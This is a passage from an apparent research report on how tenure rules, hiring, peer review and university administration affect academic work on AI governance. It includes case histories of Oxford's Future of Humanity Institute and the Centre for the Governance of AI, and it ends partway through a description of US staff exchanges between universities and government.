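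By contrast, at least 90 percent of universities of each type mentioned traditional academic outputs such as journal articles, books and grants. Half of the universities, and 75 percent of research universities, mentioned citations or other metrics. Only 9 percent of research universities specifically mentioned impact on the public. Alperin and colleagues didn't measure how many documents mention policy reports, and they stress that they can't tell whether the wording affects what faculty do.

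Faculty may not know how to read these documents either. In the focus groups reported in *Public engagement*, professors described public engagement as "icing on the cake" in tenure cases. One participant knew how a publication would affect a tenure file but not how public engagement would. A cautious candidate facing that uncertainty will probably write a journal article instead.

*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. Weighted by each country's number of researchers, 53 percent of the policies included the effects of research on society as a criterion, 61 percent included number of publications, and 63 percent included patents.

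The difference between 9 percent and 53 percent is not evidence of progress, because the two figures measure different things. Lim and colleagues studied promotion to the highest rank, which usually comes after tenure in the United States, and defined their criterion differently. They collected policies through personal networks and recorded only whether a criterion was present, so a university that mentions social impact once in a long list counts the same as one that makes it decisive. Their results do show that many universities already have a written criterion under which a candidate could present policy work.

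### Reasons for giving policy work little credit

Some of the reluctance is defensible, because committees find it hard to measure what a policy contribution achieved. One Volcker Alliance respondent pointed out that a candidate may have sat on a commission without ever speaking. Anyone who doubts a journal article can read it, and outside referees can compare it with others. A confidential memo allows neither check, and the official who received it may be too discreet or too grateful to assess it frankly.

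Rewarding influence could also affect what scholars say. In the 2019 survey, 36 percent of respondents worried that scholars who engage with policy distort their real views to please officials, and 29 percent did not. Fewer than 5 percent admitted to softening or withholding their own views because a sponsor might disapprove. The real rate is unknown, since some respondents may have been reluctant to admit it and others may be too suspicious of their colleagues. If a university counted invitations from an AI company or ministry towards tenure, scholars without tenure would face the most pressure to please them.

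Hendrix and colleagues raise the more practical objection that administrators may see no reason to reward policy work, since faculty already do a good deal of it without reward. This is more convincing for op-eds than for long, uncredited work, which scholars do less often. It also does not account for junior faculty at research universities, who do less policy work than their seniors.

Committees could answer some of these objections by judging the document instead of its influence. An outside specialist can assess whether a policy report uses evidence correctly without knowing whether any official read it. This approach would give no credit for confidential work, but it wouldn't reward candidates for pleasing officials.

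### Attempts to change the criteria

Complaints about tenure standards are much older than frontier AI. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, a review article, describes a 1989 survey of 5,000 American faculty in which 68 percent agreed that their institution needed better ways than publications to evaluate scholarly performance. Standards then moved in the other direction. In the 1980s most departments wanted excellence in at least one of research, teaching and service, but by the 2000s they expected it in all three and emphasised research most. Majority support for reform, including in the 2014 and 2019 surveys, is therefore a weak sign that reform is coming.

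Foundation money has had some effect. *Bridging the Gap* (Carroll, 2023) reviews Carnegie Corporation's efforts since 2006 to connect international relations scholars with policymakers, on which the foundation had spent $33.5 million. In 2014 it invited the 22 American members of APSIA to compete for grants, and at first wanted to require recipients to credit public engagement in their tenure rules. Several deans welcomed the signal but told the foundation that a requirement would be "a bridge too far". The foundation instead gave special consideration to universities that counted policy work in tenure reviews or extended the tenure clock for time in government.

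Five schools won grants of about $1 million each. According to the foundation's programme director, these schools later modified their tenure and promotion processes "in various ways". Carroll also reports that grantees noticed a gradual shift towards rewarding policy work and that former participants now sit on tenure committees. The review, which the foundation commissioned, contains no figures on tenure decisions. A useful test would compare the candidates these five schools tenured before and after the change with those tenured at other APSIA schools over the same period.

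More recent reforms are mostly proposals. The Computing Research Association's 2025 advice on evaluating computer scientists, for example, does not bind universities. At the November 2025 meeting of university leaders that Palissery describes, participants agreed that change would have to come from faculty, with lasting support from university leadership. They suggested setting clear expectations soon after hiring and building a database of tenure rules and reforms. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which hosted the meeting, planned further discussions. Rewriting the rules may not be enough, because Alperin and colleagues cite earlier research in which committees' attitudes did not change simply because a college had broadened its definition of scholarship.

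### Britain's scoring of research impact

Britain has linked policy influence to university funding. Under the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels periodically grade university departments' research, and public funding bodies use the grades to allocate funding. Effects outside universities made up 20 percent of the overall grade in 2014 and 25 percent in 2021. Departments document these effects in case studies, which might describe how a scholar's findings changed a regulation.

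The REF avoids some of the measurement problem because its panels judge influence after it has happened and ask for evidence. It also rewards research done long before it has any influence. In 2021, a case study could rest on research from as early as 2000 if the research met a minimum academic standard. A scholar's 2005 paper on inspecting dangerous technologies could have earned the university credit when a government used it a decade later.

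But the grade goes to the department, which needs only a few case studies. A department with 30 full-time researchers submitted three in 2021, so most of its staff could do no policy work without lowering this part of its score. Universities therefore have reason to keep and promote the few people with strong cases, but little reason to ask every junior lecturer for policy work.

Lim and colleagues recorded what promotion policies contain, not whom universities promoted, so their data can't show whether promotion panels act on that incentive or whether British scholars now gain more from policy work than they did before 2014. Under the REF's rules, a British lecturer whose published research on AI audits later shapes a regulator's guidance can bring the department money, but an equally influential memo with no original research behind it can't.

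## Studies of hiring and careers across disciplines

Researchers' career records can be used to test whether hiring favours work within a single discipline. The large career studies cover biomedicine, the physical sciences and American faculty in general, but none examines AI governance separately.

### Careers in biomedicine

The longest record is in *Slow convergence*, for which Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people with biomedical PhDs from 1970 to 2013. They calculated the share of each paper's references that were to work outside its main discipline, and scored each person by the median share for papers written around the time of the dissertation. They treated a publishing career as over after five years without a paper.

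Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 percent of researchers had stopped publishing by the eighth year. It took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped earlier than the middle group, but the penalty was smaller.

Most of the exits came when researchers were moving into faculty posts or approaching tenure. Berkes and colleagues think disciplinary departments and tenure criteria may be partly responsible, but they observed publications and not hiring decisions, so they can't distinguish a researcher who left for a better-paid job in industry from one whom every department turned down. Their publication histories come from PubMed, so a biomedical PhD who moved into economics and published only there would probably count as having stopped publishing. Highly interdisciplinary people are the most likely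 to make such a move, which may exaggerate the gap.

Weak research doesn't seem to explain the exits. Papers with a ten-percentage-point higher share of references from outside their discipline were about 1.2 percentage points less likely to fall into the bottom quarter for citations. About two-thirds of this effect came from the difference between papers with no outside references and the rest, so a few outside references brought most of the benefit.

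Berkes and colleagues warn that other fields may behave differently from biomedicine, which relies on large grants and long postdoctoral posts. In AI governance, a researcher who joins a government AI institute may never write another journal article and still have more influence on policy than before. High attrition from academic publishing would then reduce expertise in universities but not in government.

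### First faculty posts

Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, looked at hiring more directly. They studied 32,977 people who earned PhDs between 2005 and 2018 and found tenure-track posts at 355 American universities. They scored each paper from the PhD years with a standard index:

interdisciplinarity = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

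Here pᵢ is the share of the paper's references in discipline i, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of disciplines i and j, and the sum runs over every pair, including each discipline with itself. A paper that cites only one discipline scores 0. Suppose half of a paper's references are in law and half are in computer science, and the similarity of the two is 0.1. The sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the paper scores 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. With an equal split between two disciplines whose similarity is 0.6, it would score 0.2.

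In the social sciences, a score 0.1 higher was associated with 10.5 percent lower odds of a first post at a university in the top 5 percent, after adjustment for the PhD university, publications, the adviser's record and other factors. That would reduce a 6 percent chance to about 5.4 percent. The odds were 11 to 13 percent lower in the life sciences and in physics and engineering. The effect shrank when the researchers widened "top" to include more universities, and it was mostly absent in mathematics and computing.

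The penalty for interdisciplinary PhD research fell on people who took a post in the field of their PhD. It made little or no difference for those who moved to another field, and social scientists who moved to a distant field had a slightly better chance of a top post if their PhD research was more interdisciplinary. People who changed fields made up 29.6 percent of new faculty at the top 5 percent of universities, compared with 22 percent overall. A political scientist whose dissertation was half about testing AI models might therefore do better to apply to a policy or computing school than to a political science department.

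Everyone in the sample had found a tenure-track post, so the results show where interdisciplinary PhDs went but not how many did not find one. The sample also excludes law professors without a PhD. Because the index divides research into 144 disciplines, a paper that spans several neighbouring specialities can score as high as one that combines law and computing, the combination AI governance needs.

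### How a department chooses

Practice varies, but an American search for an assistant professor usually goes through these steps.

1. A department asks the dean for a post, often to replace someone who has left or to cover courses. After the dean agrees, a committee of the department's professors writes the advertisement. A subject that no department teaches has nobody to ask for it.
2. The committee reads the applications and interviews a shortlist, and the department's professors vote on whom to recommend. They can judge work in their own field in detail, and have to take the rest on trust.
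3. The candidate supplies letters from referees of the candidate's choice, usually the dissertation adviser and other mentors. A candidate trained in two fields can pick one from each.
4. Some six years later, the department chooses the outside referees for the tenure review, and has to pick a field to draw them from.

Zheng and colleagues found a pattern consistent with the second step. In the social sciences, the average interdisciplinarity of a department's existing professors correlated at 0.37 with that of its new hires, and professors at the highest-ranked universities were the least interdisciplinary. Hiring committees may not be the only cause of the correlation, since candidates also prefer to apply where colleagues share their interests.

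The fourth step is the hardest for someone who works on both model evaluation and administrative law, the law that governs what agencies may do. Suppose a paper argues that a US agency could refuse to license an AI model based on the developer's own safety tests. The argument depends on whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure, which a machine learning specialist can assess, and whether a court would accept the agency's reliance on them, which an administrative lawyer can assess. But neither specialist alone can judge whether the tests' known errors are of a kind that a court would excuse.

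An editor can recruit one legal and one technical referee, but then each evaluates only half of the paper and may assume the other has checked how the halves connect. Student editors at a law review would have no referee for the technical half. At the tenure review, an administrative lawyer might compare the author with colleagues who have published twice as much on administrative law.

### How reviewers treat mixed papers

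*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) tests whether interdisciplinary papers do worse at journals, using decisions on 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics Publishing journals between 2018 and 2022. Unlike most research on this question, the data include rejected papers. The study measures the mixture of disciplines in a paper's topic, based on its title and abstract, separately from the mixture in its references.

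| Change of one standard deviation | Chance of acceptance | Chance that a review is positive |
|---|---|---|
| More interdisciplinary topic | −1.2 points | −0.4 points |
| More interdisciplinary references | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |

Papers with broad topics fared no worse if their references were equally broad, and journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary did not penalise breadth in either topics or references. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a mixed topic is obvious to reviewers, who may doubt the authors' expertise, defend their own discipline's territory or be unsure which standards to apply. Wide references, on the other hand, may reassure reviewers that the authors know the relevant literature. Xiang and colleagues advise authors submitting to a single-discipline journal to keep the topic within the discipline and cite widely.

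These effects are small, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that they shouldn't deter anyone from interdisciplinary work. The estimates may understate the penalty, however. The study covered only manuscripts found in the OpenAlex index, which probably leaves out some rejected papers that never appeared anywhere. Papers that combine physical and social science were also scarce in these journals, so the results apply better to a paper that mixes physics with materials science than to one that mixes machine learning with administrative law.

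Software engineering offers a closer comparison, since some of its researchers study people and organisations as well as code. Participants in *Not real or too soft?* (2025) reported that reviewers called such work out of scope or lacked the expertise to judge it. They recommended focusing narrowly on what the work means for software engineering and having a lead author from the field of the journal or conference. A few suggested becoming an established researcher first. Participants may blame reviewers for rejections that their papers deserved, but their advice is consistent with the physics journals' decisions.

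### Before and after tenure

If crossing fields hurts junior researchers' careers, they might wait until they have tenure to do it. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, traced 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after it. Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and on average peaked the year before. They then stayed high in laboratory sciences but fell in political science, economics, sociology, business and mathematics, where most professors published less per year after tenure than before.

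Tripodi and colleagues found that about two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure. About a third dropped an old topic, but almost all kept at least one. Their papers also became more novel, as measured by how unusual each paper's combination of cited work was. This kind of novelty score is close to a measure of interdisciplinarity, and the two correlated at 0.887 in research cited by Xiang and colleagues. However, a smaller share of the professors' papers reached the top 5 percent for citations in their field and year.

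Tripodi and colleagues compared these professors with similar researchers in Europe, in US government laboratories and in university posts without tenure. The comparison groups showed no such break in publication rates. Novelty rose more gradually, without a sharp change at tenure, and the researchers don't claim that tenure caused the rise. Experience and job security may both contribute. Everyone in the main sample had won tenure, so the findings don't cover people who mixed fields early and lost their posts.

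Given this pattern, a political scientist who postpones work on AI governance until tenure starts years late and will probably publish less than before. Lower output may not mean less influence, though, because an official could find the scholar's evidence to a committee more useful than another article. The 2019 survey of international relations scholars found that senior professors did more policy work, which Tripodi and colleagues could not observe.

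### Posts in AI governance

Universities advertise posts in this area. The evidence is mainly individual advertisements, which show who is eligible but not how common the posts are.

Bowdoin College's *Assistant Professor of Government and Legal Studies (AI)* is a July 2026 advertisement for a tenure-track political scientist who studies the law or regulation of AI, or the use of AI in policy-making. The professor will join the government department and help teach the introductory course in comparative politics or international relations, so a lawyer or computer scientist would struggle to qualify. The post is one of ten across disciplines funded by a $50 million gift from Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Group hires like this skip the first step of an ordinary search because a donor or university president supplies the theme and the money. Bowdoin's department still decides what the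 professor teaches and expects a PhD in political science or a related field. It posted the advertisement 359 days before the job starts, longer than any of the ten policy windows described earlier.

In April 2026, a notice on the job board of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, invited applications for the first AI Risk Governance Fellow at the University of Alabama's law school. The fellow can work on administrative law, liability or international coordination on AI safety, which is very close to frontier AI governance. The contract lasts one year, with a possible second, and can't lead to tenure. It is meant to prepare the fellow for the tenure-track market in law, where other schools' hiring committees will decide whether they want a specialist in AI risk.

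Other advertisements come from less obvious places:

- The University of Warwick in England sought an assistant professor of language technologies and AI governance for its School of Modern Languages and Cultures, according to IATIS's *Job Opportunity*. The post is permanent.
- At the University of North Carolina, an information school and a research centre on technology and public life jointly invited applications for a tenure-track post on AI and its social, organisational and ethical setting (UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Assistant Professorship on AI* (2025) gives the details).
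- Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* places AI safety in a school of computing, but its examples are attacks on AI systems, bot detection and platform integrity.

Only some of these posts concern control of the most capable models. A search for "AI governance" would find Warwick's post, which may have more to do with translation, but miss Bowdoin's.

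The available counts of job advertisements cover AI in general. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, searched PhilJobs, the main English-language site for philosophy posts. The share of advertisements that mentioned AI or a related term rose from about 1 percent in 2013 to 16 percent in 2025, though the figure for any year may be off by a tenth or more. A commenter on *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers* notes that the share rose between 2023 and 2025 because the total number of advertisements fell, not because AI posts increased. Many of the AI posts are probably in ethics or philosophy of mind, so they indicate interest in AI but not in its regulation.

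In *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, Wills (2024) counted 865 tenure-track posts at 423 institutions for 2024 and warned that searches don't always end in hires. A secondary source, AcademicJobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, reports 588 posts at 311 institutions for 2026, with 29 percent (about 170) in AI, data mining or machine learning. Computing departments are evidently willing to hire in AI, and Zheng and colleagues found little penalty for mixed training in computing. But a department short of people to teach machine learning has a reason to prefer someone who builds models over someone who studies how to regulate them.

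These figures can't show that there is a shortage of AI governance posts, let alone that penalties for crossing disciplines caused one, because advertisements don't show how many qualified people applied. Teaching needs and money would limit the number of posts even if committees had no bias against interdisciplinary candidates. Bowdoin's post, for example, exists because of a gift. Universities can also share the cost of interdisciplinary posts with policy bodies, though this has its own difficulties.

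### What disciplines contribute

There is a reasonable case for training people in one field first. An administrative lawyer knows how courts have treated technical evidence from other industries, and a computer scientist knows how a test can give a reassuring result by accident. Someone with shallow knowledge of both fields may miss mistakes that either specialist would catch, and an official cannot easily tell when this has happened. Because departments insist on methods, outsiders have some assurance that a candidate can do at least one kind of work properly.

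Evidence from biomedicine partly supports this route. Berkes and colleagues found that the field became more interdisciplinary mainly because researchers who began in one discipline broadened later. Those researchers gained slightly less in citations from interdisciplinary papers than researchers who had been interdisciplinary from the start, so they may never fully catch up. Some funders support the change of direction. The National Academies' *Outcomes and Impacts of Convergence* discusses the Mellon Foundation's New Directions fellowships, which attract scholars who have tenure in one field and want to pursue another.

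Specialists can also combine their knowledge without changing careers. Park, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, found that grants from within a discipline can support successful interdisciplinary work. In AI governance, an administrative lawyer and a machine-learning researcher could write the paper on licensing together and correct each other's sections before peer review. Their departments would still have to decide how much credit each deserved. The lawyer might also publish the legal argument as a separate article, since administrative lawyers could judge all of it.

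## Case histories of university centres and shared posts

Even a university research centre with its own funding and subject must belong to a larger unit, which employs its staff, accepts its grants and approves its contracts. Two Oxford groups that did much of the early academic work on AI governance ran into trouble with these arrangements, and one left the university while the other closed. The people involved have published unusually frank accounts, though most of them come from one side.

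### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of initial funding from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and studied large questions about humanity's future. AI became a main subject in the 2010s. The institute's administrative home was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

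Sandberg, who worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed, gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Bostrom, the director, wanted to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures but at first could not. The institute had only three other salaried researchers, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship. Outside faculty sat on its appointment panels, which narrowed the choice of recruits. Staff also took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, so peer review shaped their early work.

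Private money loosened these constraints. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human abilities, attracted donors to the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from the largest donation the faculty had ever received. The institute grew to about 40 staff. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that researchers had no teaching duties and felt less and less pressure to publish in traditional ways.

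In exchange, the institute's researchers gave up job security. Sandberg writes that dismissing people is practically impossible at Oxford, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended about 30 percent of them. He considers this a strength because it let the institute take chances on unusual people. The short contracts also made the institute easy to close, since the faculty could let them run out.

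### Freeze and closure

Relations with the faculty worsened as the institute grew. Staff invented a joke unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

In 2020 the faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring or raising money. It occasionally allowed exceptions, but by June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. Sandberg attributes the large unspent part of the £13.3 million to this freeze and, before the freeze, to the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

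The freeze came at a bad time for anyone who wanted academics to advise on AI, because it covered the months when the British government prepared the Bletchley summit and President Biden's officials wrote Executive Order 14110. An institute that had worked on AI risk for over a decade could not freely recruit then, although it had funds.

The best-documented loss was the failure to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led the project, which in early 2020 forecast the spread of the virus and advised officials in several governments. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Ough reports that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers. In *The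 Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of Ough's book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Kulveit describes a mismatch between the speed of the crisis and the speed at which universities process grants. He feared the same would be true of other risks the institute studied.

Kulveit could publish his forecasts online without waiting for a journal, but nobody at the university could process a grant in time. A similar problem could easily arise in AI governance, where a team that tests models may need to hire engineers within weeks.

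Researchers still reached policymakers during these years. In 2021 they co-wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government. An institute can advise officials while it shrinks, because the advice draws on what its staff already know, but it loses the ability to take on new work.

### Oxford's explanation

Oxford has said very little about the closure. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided, after such consideration, to close the institute. A spokesperson gave a similar answer to the student newspaper, Cherwell, calling the decision difficult and thanking the researchers (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). The faculty's chair from 2018, whom several staff blamed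 for the deterioration, declined to comment to Ough.

The only specific reason on record comes through Bostrom, who told Ough that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. The reason is believable because the institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. A faculty office set up to support philosophy teaching had to process visas, software contracts and international grants for a body that was growing much faster than the office was.

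The institute also made this work harder. Its staff used Gmail when the university required Outlook, and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These are small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that the institute constantly suffered serious harm from being uncooperative. Sandberg concedes that it put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would be received.

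Some of the criticism was about management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that the letter set the institute back administratively by about a year.

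### Rival explanations

Two scandals also damaged the institute's reputation. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to causes close to the institute's, collapsed in fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and that he could return to his duties.

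Neither scandal can explain the freeze, which began about two years before them. They could have influenced the decision to let the contracts lapse, which came a few months after Bostrom's return. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played a part and was told it had not. A commenter on the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, who had been consulted in a review of the institute's position in Oxford, says the relationship was highly dysfunctional before the email became public.

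The philosophers may not have valued the institute's work, which is a more interesting possibility for AI governance. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was ideas that could improve the world. Another commenter in the forum thread sympathised with Oxford, saying that the line between inquiry and activism had become blurred and citing a proposal for a national institute for biological security as an example. That proposal might have been more useful to an official than anything else the institute wrote that year.

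If Bowerman is right, peer review mattered indirectly. A faculty that cared about the institute's output might have spent more effort on its paperwork, but nobody rejected the institute's advice because it lacked referees' approval. The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from staff and outside observers and no member of the faculty has publicly confirmed it.

A simpler explanation, from a contributor to *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, is that Oxford has niches where unusual groups can survive, and the institute outgrew its niche. This fits the order of events better than the scandals do, because relations worsened after the large grants and the freeze came two years after the second one.

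The sources are not neutral. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough spoke to critics as well as admirers, but the magazine that published his article disclosed that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest funder. Former staff and the university agree on the dates but not on the motives, and only the faculty's internal records could settle that disagreement.

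### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a Yale research group in 2016. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, moved the work to Oxford the following year as part of the Future of Humanity Institute, where it became the largest team. In 2021 it left the university and became an independent non-profit.

Sandberg writes that GovAI left Oxford to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. GovAI's own announcement said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior role. The university told the centre that he could not hold both appointments and that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on his Oxford appointment. The announcement added that the team had previously considered founding a non-profit because overheads would be much lower and the team could expand its activities. Most members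 of GovAI's network already worked elsewhere.

These accounts are compatible, since the refused appointment determined when the centre left and the administrative burden made leaving attractive. But Sandberg's version leaves out the refusal, for which the university had a good reason. GovAI studied how states should regulate AI companies, and its director was about to work for one. A reader of the announcement immediately asked how a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee could study regulation that might hurt DeepMind's owner, and an Oxford administrator could reasonably have asked the same question.

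Whether that was the university's reason is unknown. Oxford has allowed some such combinations. Yee Whye Teh, for example, has been a professor of statistics there while working as a researcher at DeepMind. Dafoe's case may have differed because of his subject, the seniority of his new role or departmental practice. A rule that allowed a statistician, but not a scholar of AI regulation, to work for an AI company would make some sense.

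Becoming independent let GovAI decide how to handle its conflict of interest, but did not remove it. GovAI's representatives told a reader that they aimed for a board where no one sector (industry, government or academia) held a majority, and that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from any decision it affected. When GovAI relaunched, Dafoe became its president and adviser while heading a strategy and governance team at DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel led the organisation as acting director. Garfinkel also kept his fellowship at FHI, so the new organisation still shared staff with the university it had left.

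The move also required the team to form a board, raise its own money and build an administration. During the change, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, acted as its temporary fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing its funds. A group without such a neighbour, or without donors ready to pay for an office, would have found it much harder to leave.

GovAI has since grown steadily. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that its research team expanded from 11 to 17 people in a year and that 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. Its researchers wrote about how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, how regulators might supervise those companies, and whether American firms save money by building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AI companies and governments increasingly asked it for advice. Former fellows went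 to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places.

Annual reports are partly written for donors, and GovAI would probably have grown in any case because demand for its subject rose sharply after ChatGPT. A group that left Oxford in 2021 to study a less sought-after subject would not have had the same success. Still, GovAI could hire to meet that demand, which FHI could not do in the same years.

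GovAI's researchers continued to publish peer-reviewed work after it left the university. Its list of publications includes papers in International Organization, a leading political science journal, and in Science and NeurIPS. The researchers can submit a long study to a journal or post an urgent one on GovAI's website, and their jobs do not depend on a tenure committee's view of that choice.

### Employment rules and peer review

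The main difficulties in both cases were hiring approvals, grant processing, pay scales and rules on outside employment. The cases are often cited as proof that academic publishing is too slow for AI, but staff at both groups could put a report online the day they finished it, and by the late 2010s few of them were under pressure to do otherwise.

Most researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were on short contracts and would not be considered for tenure, so they had little reason to avoid policy writing to protect a tenure case. They also lacked tenure's protection, and had to find other jobs when the faculty let their contracts lapse.

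Discipline did matter in hiring. Sandberg writes that senior appointments were almost impossible for anyone whose home discipline was not philosophy, and that the faculty's preference for conventional academic backgrounds excluded some good candidates. This fits the wider evidence on hiring across departments, but here the barrier was the rules of a host faculty that had little to do with the institute's work. Moving the institute elsewhere might have removed that barrier. Staff discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, but it never happened, and they suspected the philosophers of preventing it.

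Staff also saw a drawback in not having to publish. In 2019 they listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many entries concerned administrative problems, including a hiring freeze. Another, which got ten votes when the most popular got 15, was that too much research stayed in private documents and never influenced anyone outside. Journal and funder deadlines at least force a team to finish something that others can read.

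### Centres that stayed inside universities

Other centres have lived more easily with their universities, and their arrangements vary in ways that may matter. The table compares five cases.

| Centre | Home | Typical research posts | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | contracts of two or three years | books, papers, technical reports |
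| Global Priorities Institute, 2018–2025 | University of Oxford | academic fellowships and predoctoral places | journal articles, working papers |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford Martin School | mainly fixed-term research posts | reports, workshops, briefings |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Georgetown's School of Foreign Service | staff posts outside the tenure track | policy reports, data tools, translations |
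| GovAI since 2021 | independent non-profit | one-year visits and research fellowships | reports, papers, training |

The Global Priorities Institute is the closest comparison to FHI, because it also dealt with the Faculty of Philosophy's administration and studied some of the same questions. It worked much more conventionally, and its philosophers, economists and psychologists published in the leading journals of their fields. All 14 placements it lists for graduates of its economics programme are at universities, including MIT, Chicago and Zurich, while GovAI's list of destinations includes a legislature and a government institute.

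Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute as a comparable centre that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy and was easier for academics to understand. It closed at the end of July 2025, a little over a year after FHI, and its history does not include a reason. The closure weakens the idea that a centre can secure its future by publishing in the right journals, though the money may have run out or the founders may have finished their planned work.

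The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is based in the Oxford Martin School, a part of the same university that supports research across departments and encourages it to be useful to policymakers. The School also gave FHI its first funding, but FHI's staff worked under the philosophy faculty's administration. Robert Trager, one of the Initiative's directors, led GovAI's strategic modelling team in 2022, so at least one researcher moved from the independent organisation to a university centre.

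The Initiative spends much of its effort on workshops and panels. According to AIGI's *Autumn Newsletter*, its 2025 ICML workshop on technical AI governance accepted 64 of 80 submissions, and the invited speakers included the head of the EU's AI Office. Authors had a chance to discuss their papers with the official whose staff enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, an opportunity that journals do not offer. The Initiative also organised panels on AI safety at a United Nations summit in Geneva, and workshops there with government representatives, AI companies and standards bodies.

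Of the university centres, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) most resembles a think tank. It opened in Washington in 2019 with $55 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and is part of a policy school whose students and teachers often move in and out of government. Its researchers write reports on subjects such as computer chips, China's AI industry and the testing of AI systems, translate Chinese documents that officials could not otherwise read, and publish on the centre's own site. Few of them are candidates for tenure, so they lose nothing by writing a report instead of a journal article. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, left for the White House in 2021.

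CSET's case suggests that a university can house fast policy research if the unit responsible for it expects that kind of work. Briefings for Congress are normal work in a school of foreign service, but a philosophy faculty would probably regard them as a distraction, whatever their quality. CSET also started with far more money than the Oxford groups and is a few miles from the officials it advises. Any of these differences could explain why it faced fewer difficulties than they did.

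Five cases are too few to separate such causes. They are also a biased sample, because people write histories of famous centres that fail or leave, and seldom of small centres that stay on good terms with their deans. Two of the five dealt with the same faculty, so its habits may explain a good deal of what looks like a problem with universities in general. No one can observe what GovAI would have done if Oxford had approved Dafoe's second job.

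A better study would list every university centre on AI policy founded since about 2015, with its home unit, funding, contracts and any closure date, and compare them with independent organisations founded in the same years. It would have to account for non-profits closing too, usually when a donor loses interest. The Oxford cases are good evidence that administrative rules can stop a policy centre from working, but a reliable estimate of how often this happens would need a study like this.

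### Lending professors to government

A professor can also advise a government through a shared post, in which someone holds formal roles at a university and a policy body at the same time, or goes on loan from one to the other. The main American route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies exchange staff with universities, state and local governments and some non-profit bodies. The National Science Foundation has long used it to bring in professors to manage research grants for a few years.

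The agency, the university and the professor make a written agreement under these terms:

- **Length:** up to two years, which the agency can extend to four.
- **Eligibility:** the person must have worked for the university for at least 90 days in a regular post. Students employed as research or teaching assistants do not qualify.
- **Status:** the professor either stays a university employee on detail to the agency or takes a temporary federal appointment.
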